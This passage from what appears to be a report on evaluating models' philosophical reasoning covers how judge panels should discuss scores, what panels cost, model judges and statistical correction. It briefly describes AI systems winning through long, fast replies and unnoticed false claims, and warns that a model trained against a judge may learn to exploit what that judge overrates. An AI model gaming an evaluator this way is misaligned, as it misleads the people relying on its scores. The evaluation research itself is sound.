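The evidence that length and speed helped the AI win is more worrying for a live panel. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants also rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Some of that drop may have been fair, since a longer reply has room for better arguments.

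But the participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Expert judges should do better in their own field, but a model that makes 30 claims in a few minutes may leave them no time to check any. If they all assume the claims are true, they will share the error. Limiting the length of replies and pausing after each one would help. An evaluator who tests whether judges reward padding could also pad replies with weak or false claims.

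### Whether judges should discuss their scores

Discussion can correct errors that averaging can't. Suppose two judges accept Model A's mistaken objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument and give the objection 8 and 9, while a third sees that the first premise contains no "ought" and gives it 1. The average is 6 and the median is 8, and both are far too high. If the third judge explains the mistake, the others can check the premise and lower their scores.

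The discussion could just as easily go wrong. If the judge who gave the 9 is a famous ethicist and speaks first, the third judge may assume they missed something and raise their score to 8. In both cases the judges end up in close agreement, so the final scores alone can't show which happened.

Many of the large disagreements among raters of philosophical arguments came from misreadings and miscounts that discussion could fix. But judges in the gymnastics experiment converged after learning only each other's marks, so greater agreement may be conformity. The model judges in the New York University exams also agreed much more after reading each other's scores and evidence, perhaps through both correction and conformity. These cases suggest that judges should exchange reasons before scores, though none compares the effects of each.

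An evaluator can get most of the benefit of discussion without losing the independent scores:

1. Hide the model's name and developer, and put all the answers in the same format. Afterwards, ask the judges to guess which model they saw. If they often guess correctly, the answers gave it away.
2. Have each judge privately record a score and a short reason after the first answer, before hearing anyone else's questions.
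3. Collect follow-up questions in writing and have one person ask them. Each judge then privately records a second score.
4. Let the judges discuss their reasons without mentioning scores. The most senior judge speaks last, and anyone who claims that the model made a mistake points to the passage.
5. Have each judge privately record a final score, and a reason for any change.
6. Keep all the scores, and publish the final ones beside those from before the discussion.

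The evaluator should calculate agreement from the scores recorded before the discussion, and ideally also from those recorded before the follow-up questions. The final scores still show which disputes discussion couldn't settle.

The evaluator can test whether discussion improves the final scores by planting errors in some of the arguments. If discussion lowers the scores of the flawed arguments but not the sound ones, it is correcting oversights, whereas an equal drop in both means the judges are only becoming stricter. The evaluator can also check the judges' recorded reasons for signs of deference. A judge who keeps moving towards the same colleague's view without citing a passage to explain why is probably deferring to that colleague.

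## What a panel costs, and how far model judges can reduce it

Private scores, written follow-ups and a discussion of reasons all add to the time judges spend on each answer. An evaluator pays for that time and for the questions, and the relative size of the two costs affects how many judges are worth hiring.

### The cost of one question

Suppose one model answers a new question in front of a panel, and the evaluator pays everyone $100 an hour. The times are invented.

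| Work | Time | Cost | The evaluator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an unseen question and its part of the rubric | 2 hours | $200 | Once per question |
| A second philosopher's check of the question | 30 minutes | $50 | Once per question |
| A moderator, who puts the follow-ups to the model | 30 minutes | $50 | Once per session |
| Preparation | 12 minutes | $20 | For each judge |
| Session and private scores | 24 minutes | $40 | For each judge |
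| Discussion and final score | 15 minutes | $25 | For each judge |
| Share of scheduling and training | 9 minutes | $15 | For each judge |

The question costs $300 before anyone has judged the answer, and each judge adds $100. A panel of three therefore costs $600 per answer.

The last row assumes that each judge's training is spread over a dozen or more questions. If a judge worked on only one question, two hours of training would raise that judge's cost towards $300. This is a reason not to use a new judge for every question, although that design gave the best reliability for a fixed number of ratings.

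Live sessions are also harder to arrange than marking at home. If each judge is free in 30% of time slots, and their calendars are unrelated, three judges are all free in fewer than 3% of them.

### How many judges to pay for

Let c be the cost of a question and d the cost of each judge. Let Q be the variance from models being unusually good or bad on particular questions, and J the error variance of one judge's score. A budget of B pays for B/(c + kd) questions with k judges each. If every question has new judges, the error variance of a model's average is

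(Q + J/k)(c + kd)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives Qc + Jd + kQd + Jc/k, all divided by B. The first two terms don't depend on the number of judges. The third grows with it and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting kQd = Jc/k gives

k* = √[(c/d) × (J/Q)]

An evaluator should hire more judges per question when questions are expensive or judges are noisy, and fewer when judges are expensive or models perform unevenly across questions. In the earlier made-up panel, Q was 0.30 and the two judge-related components totalled 0.45, so J/Q is 1.5. At $300 per question and $100 per judge, the best number of judges per question, k*, is √(3 × 1.5), or about 2.1.

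The table shows what $12,000 buys for one model, with the same variances.

| Judges per question | Cost per question | Questions | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| 2 | $500 | 24 | 0.022 | 0.82 |
| 3 | $600 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.82 |
| 5 | $800 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.79 |
| 9 | $1,200 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.74 |

Two judges are best, but one or three are nearly as good, so an evaluator can use the formula with rough estimates of the variances. Hiring nine judges would waste a lot of money.

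If the same people judge every question, the best panel size with these numbers changes to about five judges, and the panel's reliability is only 0.74.

The value of k* also changes if several models answer the same questions. With ten models, the $250 for writing and checking each question comes to $25 per model, while the moderator still costs $50 per session. The cost per question for each model falls from $300 to $75, and k* falls to about 1.1. It is still worth paying a second judge to score a random sample of the answers, to measure agreement.

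Studies of annotation also favour few judges. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each of n documents than when two people rated each of n/2. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed number of labels over all the items predicted the full panel's votes better than concentrating them on a few. This held at all 15 budgets tested, though the paper warns that it isn't a universal rule. Both studies count only the ratings as a cost. If questions are free, k* is zero, which in practice means one judge. Unseen philosophy questions aren't free, so a panel has more reason to use a second judge.

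### Hours and pay in real evaluations

Two recent projects show what it takes to have experts judge professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), managers and other business experts scored six models' advice on 413 problems that European executives might face.

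| Project | What one person judges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | A critique of a short text | 5 to 15 minutes |
| *EuroExec* | One model's answer, averaging about 7,500 words | About 50 minutes |
| *GDPval* | A comparison of two pieces of work | Over an hour |

In *EuroExec*, an evaluator needed five hours for a question with six answers, an average of 50 minutes per answer. Reading 7,500 words at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour. Limiting answers to 600 words avoids most of that reading and may save more money than any change in the number of judges.

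The 2,140 ratings of philosophical arguments would take 178 to 535 hours at 5 to 15 minutes each, and longer texts take more.

In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, grading took 109 minutes on average the first time a grader saw a task. They valued that time at $86, or about $47 an hour, using median wages in each occupation. They note that this probably underestimates the true cost, because their experts were unusually experienced. At $47 an hour, the 2,140 ratings would cost about $8,400 to $25,000, and at $100 an hour, twice as much.

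OpenAI took three samples from each model on each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each sample. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At $47 an hour, grading one model costs about $94,000 if a comparison takes one hour and $170,000 if it takes 109 minutes. For seven models, the total is between $650,000 and $1.2 million. These estimates are rough because graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work in one sitting.

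Recruitment and question writing add to these costs. OpenAI screened experts who applied to write tasks with a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of them. Each task then went through five human reviews on average. *EuroExec* accepted a question only if a weaker model's answer met no more than 60% of the question writer's checklist, and writers needed about 30 attempts on average to get a question accepted. A philosophy panel that wants questions hard enough to separate strong models could easily spend more than the two hours in the example.

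With two evaluators per question, *EuroExec* took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues later found that 150 questions, or about 1,500 hours, would have been enough to rank the six models, based on repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their results. The ranking was clear even though any two evaluators agreed on the better of a typical pair of answers to the same question only about two thirds of the time.

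An evaluator can use this finding by judging in batches and stopping when the ranking is clear, using a statistical test designed for repeated looks at the data. The number of questions needed depends on how close the models are in quality. The best model in *EuroExec* met the pass mark on 57% of the questions and the worst on 18%, so separating two models of nearly equal quality could take far more than 150 questions.

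### More models, new versions and used questions

The total cost rises with each model an evaluator adds. Suppose a set has 24 questions and two judges score each answer. At the example's prices, writing and checking the questions costs $6,000, and judging each model costs another $6,000.

| Plan | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One model | $12,000 |
| Ten models | $66,000 |
| Ten models, three runs each | $186,000 |
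| One baseline and twelve monthly versions, same questions | $84,000 |
| Twelve monthly versions, new questions each month | $216,000 |

The last row is expensive because scores on different questions aren't comparable, so the judges have to score both the new version and the previous one on each month's new questions.

Reusing questions is cheaper, but it makes the scores harder to trust, because later models may train on a question or a good answer to it once either is public. Arnal and colleagues suggest that questions without a single correct answer suffer less from this. That is plausible, but a model can still memorise the best objection to a particular argument. An evaluator who puts an unpublished question to a hosted model sends it to the developer's servers, and so needs an agreement about what happens to it. The larger edition of the argument dataset is private, and Epoch AI notes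 that researchers have to request access.

Judges also learn from repeated questions. After hearing 20 models discuss Aunt Dahlia, a judge knows the usual answers and may become stricter or lose interest.

As a compromise, the evaluator can replace a third of the questions each month. The judges then score the new model version on all 24 questions and the previous version on only the eight new ones. This costs $10,000 a month, or $132,000 for the year including the first set. The judges should also rescore a few old transcripts without knowing which they are, because a change in their standards would otherwise look like a change in the models.

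Repeated runs are harder to justify because they reuse the same question. If the money is for ranking models, new questions will usually help more.

### Borrowing judges from an existing contest

An evaluator can avoid many of these costs by entering a model in a contest that people already judge. The organisers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had problems, a marking scheme and experienced judges for the human contestants, so marking a few extra scripts cost comparatively little. The contestants' scores also provided a baseline for the AI results. An evaluator setting up a new panel would have to pay people to produce one.

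But the host decides what gets tested and when. The Olympiad has six problems and takes place once a year. With the variances in the earlier example, six questions can't give a reliability above 0.67, even if the judges make no errors. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model next week can't use an annual contest.

Epoch AI's other suggestions, such as best-paper prizes and law reviews, fit conceptual reasoning better but provide less information. A prize committee may name one winner without scoring the rest, and a journal may only accept or reject. Neither result shows which step of an argument failed. Many journal reviewers are unpaid, so a developer who submitted 500 model-written papers would be relying on them to evaluate its model for free. The developer would also need the editors' consent.

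Philosophy departments that hold oral exams might be the best hosts for a live test, because their examiners already question people and score them soon afterwards. A department could add one model to each day of exams and have the examiners question it by text chat. The department would have to agree, and the examiners would need a marking scheme that works for both students and models.

### The price of a model judge

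Model judges are much cheaper. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, made 129,770 requests to a panel of five commercial models, and the scoring calls cost $236.69, or less than a fifth of a cent per request. Most requests involved short texts, so a long session would cost more, but the New York University oral exams still cost only about 42 cents per student.

At these prices, a developer could score every new version of a model every day. The scores are useful only if they track qualified people's judgments of the same answers.

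### A judge trained on expert ratings

Training a model judge on experts' scores can bring its scores closer to theirs. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does this with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B, using ratings from the dataset of philosophical arguments.

The model reads a position and a critique and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training shifts the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's score, so an answer close to the expert's is penalised much less than a distant one. The model doesn't write any reasoning first, which makes each rating quick and removes random variation between runs.

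In the test, the judge ranked critiques of the same position, and its error counted each pair in the wrong order in proportion to the difference between the expert's scores. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. On one of the five test splits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve.

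The improvement came mainly from recognising bad critiques. One split had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none that high. Some of these critiques were in the dataset because they had fooled other model judges, so the untrained model's error rate may be higher here than it would be on ordinary text.

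The trained judge kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so it hadn't just memorised phrases. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed after three passes but improved with longer training.

The three-pass version used about 343 critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes each, that is roughly 29 to 86 hours of expert time, which isn't much for a judge that can then score any number of critiques. But a model trained mostly on Emery Cooper's ratings will learn her mistakes along with her good judgement. The judge has also been tested only on short written critiques, not on a conversation in which a model defends itself.

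Using such a judge to train other models is riskier than using it to score them, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to write whatever the judge overrates. The project's researchers expect this to be a major problem.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

OpenAI's model judge for *GDPval*, which chose between two pieces of work, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Without ties, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the model judge achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It did worse at judging work from strong OpenAI models than work from other developers' models. The judge was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They still recommend human graders.

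Han and Kim tested a way to improve model judges by clarifying their rubrics without using any human scores. They split each rubric into criteria, found the ones the five model judges disagreed on most, and had another model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this raised alpha among the model judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria instead had almost no effect.

But the judges' rank correlation with human experts didn't improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any gain was small. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. An unclear rubric may partly explain why the model judges disagreed with each other, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed with people.

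*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of scientific literature. In the study, 105 researchers compared anonymous drafts by people and AI systems on topics the researchers knew. The columns of the table below show, in order, how often two experts agreed, how often two model judges agreed, and how often a model judge agreed with an expert.

| Quality | Two experts | Two model judges | Model judge and expert |
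|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Support for claims | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Structure | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Research suggestions | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

On support for claims and research suggestions, the model judge agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did, so this measure doesn't show it to be worse than a typical expert. But on overall usefulness, the experts shared a standard that the model judges missed. The experts ranked the human drafts first of ten systems, and the model judge ranked them eighth.

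Zhao and colleagues then gave the model judge similar comparisons that experts had already decided, plus research suggestions taken from human drafts. The rank correlation between its ordering of the ten systems and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. With only ten systems, an interval around 0.79 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.95. The gain was larger than with the same number of random examples, and it carried over to areas of AI that the researchers had held out.

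Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open-weight models as judges of replies to hateful posts. In one setting, two of the models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.76, but neither had a kappa above 0.21 with the experts. Most of the 12 models were older, and newer ones may do better. One model agreed more with the experts, at no extra cost, when it scored each reply separately and the researchers compared the scores (kappa 0.35) than when it compared two replies directly (0.25).

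Agreement among model judges therefore doesn't justify leaving out human judges. An evaluator has to compare the two on the same type of answer, ideally including some answers in which a fluent argument is wrong.

### Correcting a model judge with a few human scores

A biased model judge can still be useful if people measure its bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap model predictions with a small number of human scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation.

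Suppose a model judge scores 1,000 of Model A's answers, and people and the model judge both score another 50, chosen at random. The corrected average is

average model-judge score on the 1,000 + average of (human score − model-judge score) on the 50

The model judge might give the 1,000 answers an average of 7.2, which may be too generous. On the other 50, its average is 6.9 and the human average is 6.0, so it overrates Model A by 0.9. The corrected average is 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3. This is higher than the human average of 6.0 because the model judge scored the 50 answers lower than the 1,000, which suggests that the 50 were slightly worse than usual.

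The error variance of the corrected average is

(variance of model-judge scores)/1,000 + (variance of the differences)/50

If human and model-judge scores each have a variance of 4 and correlate at 0.8, the differences between them have a variance of 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6. The corrected average then has an error variance of 0.036, with 0.004 from the model judge's average and 1.6/50 = 0.032 from the correction. The average of the 50 human scores alone would have an error variance of 4/50 = 0.08. Without the model judge, matching the corrected average's precision would take about 111 human scores.

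Correcting with a poor model judge makes the estimate less precise than using the human scores alone. In this example, that happens when the correlation is below 0.5, because the differences between the human and model scores then vary more than the human scores do. A later version, PPI++, solves this by giving the model judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores badly.

Even with this improvement and unlimited free model scores, the number of human scores needed for a given precision can fall by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the model judge's scores and the human scores.

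| Correlation with human scores | Human scores needed, instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.85 | 28 |

The last row shows the estimated ceiling for the dataset of philosophical arguments, so even a perfect model judge could replace at most about 72% of the human scores there.

The saving can be very small in practice. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same answer as people in 68% of chatbot comparisons. If each side wins about half the time and there are no ties, this implies a correlation of about 0.37, which would save at most 13% of the human votes. The paper tries to increase the saving by predicting where the model will agree with people and filtering its labels accordingly.

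### When the correction saves money

If each of the 1,000 extra answers in the example needed its own unseen question, writing and checking those questions would cost $250,000, far more than paying people to judge another 61 answers.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out what share of answers people should score. It depends on how much a human score costs compared with a model score, and on how large the model judge's errors are compared with the variation in human scores. The best share is

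p = √[(cost of an answer and its model score / cost of a human score) × E/(V − E)]

where V is the variance of human scores and E is the model judge's mean squared error. When p comes out above 1, or E is at least as large as V, people should score everything. In the example, V is 4 and E is 1.6 once the evaluator has subtracted the average overrating of 0.9. If a human score costs $100, then

- with a new $250 question for every answer, p is about 1.3, so people should score every answer;
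- with ten models sharing each question, the question costs $25 per answer and people should score about 41% of them;
- with questions that already exist and model scores at five cents each, people should score about 2%.

The correction therefore suits an evaluator who has many unused questions or can easily generate variations, such as new versions of the Aunt Dahlia argument with different premises. It helps little if the evaluator struggles to write 24 good questions. The 2% figure is also too low for a small study, because 2% of 1,000 answers is only 20 human scores, and a few odd ones could distort the correction.

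People and the model judge must also score the same thing. If people score a model after ten minutes of follow-up questions and the model judge scores only its first answer, the difference between their scores partly reflects what the questioning revealed. If a live panel is used, the sessions without it would need follow-up questions too, probably from another model.

The 50 answers also have to be a random sample. If people scored only the answers on which several model judges disagree, the simple formula would give the wrong correction, because those answers aren't typical. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* describes newer methods that let an evaluator choose answers based on earlier results. The correction moves the scores towards what people would have given, so it doesn't remove errors that the human judges share.

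Each model needs its own sample of human scores. If the model judge overrates Model A by 0.9 and Model B by 0.2, applying Model A's correction to both would put Model B 0.7 points too low. A new version of Model A also needs its own sample, because it may have learned to write in a style the model judge overrates. A developer who tested a new version every week, with 50 human scores at $100 each, would spend $260,000 a year on human judges. It would probably make more sense to use the model judge alone for the weekly tests, to detect large changes, and to pay human judges when a release depends on the result.
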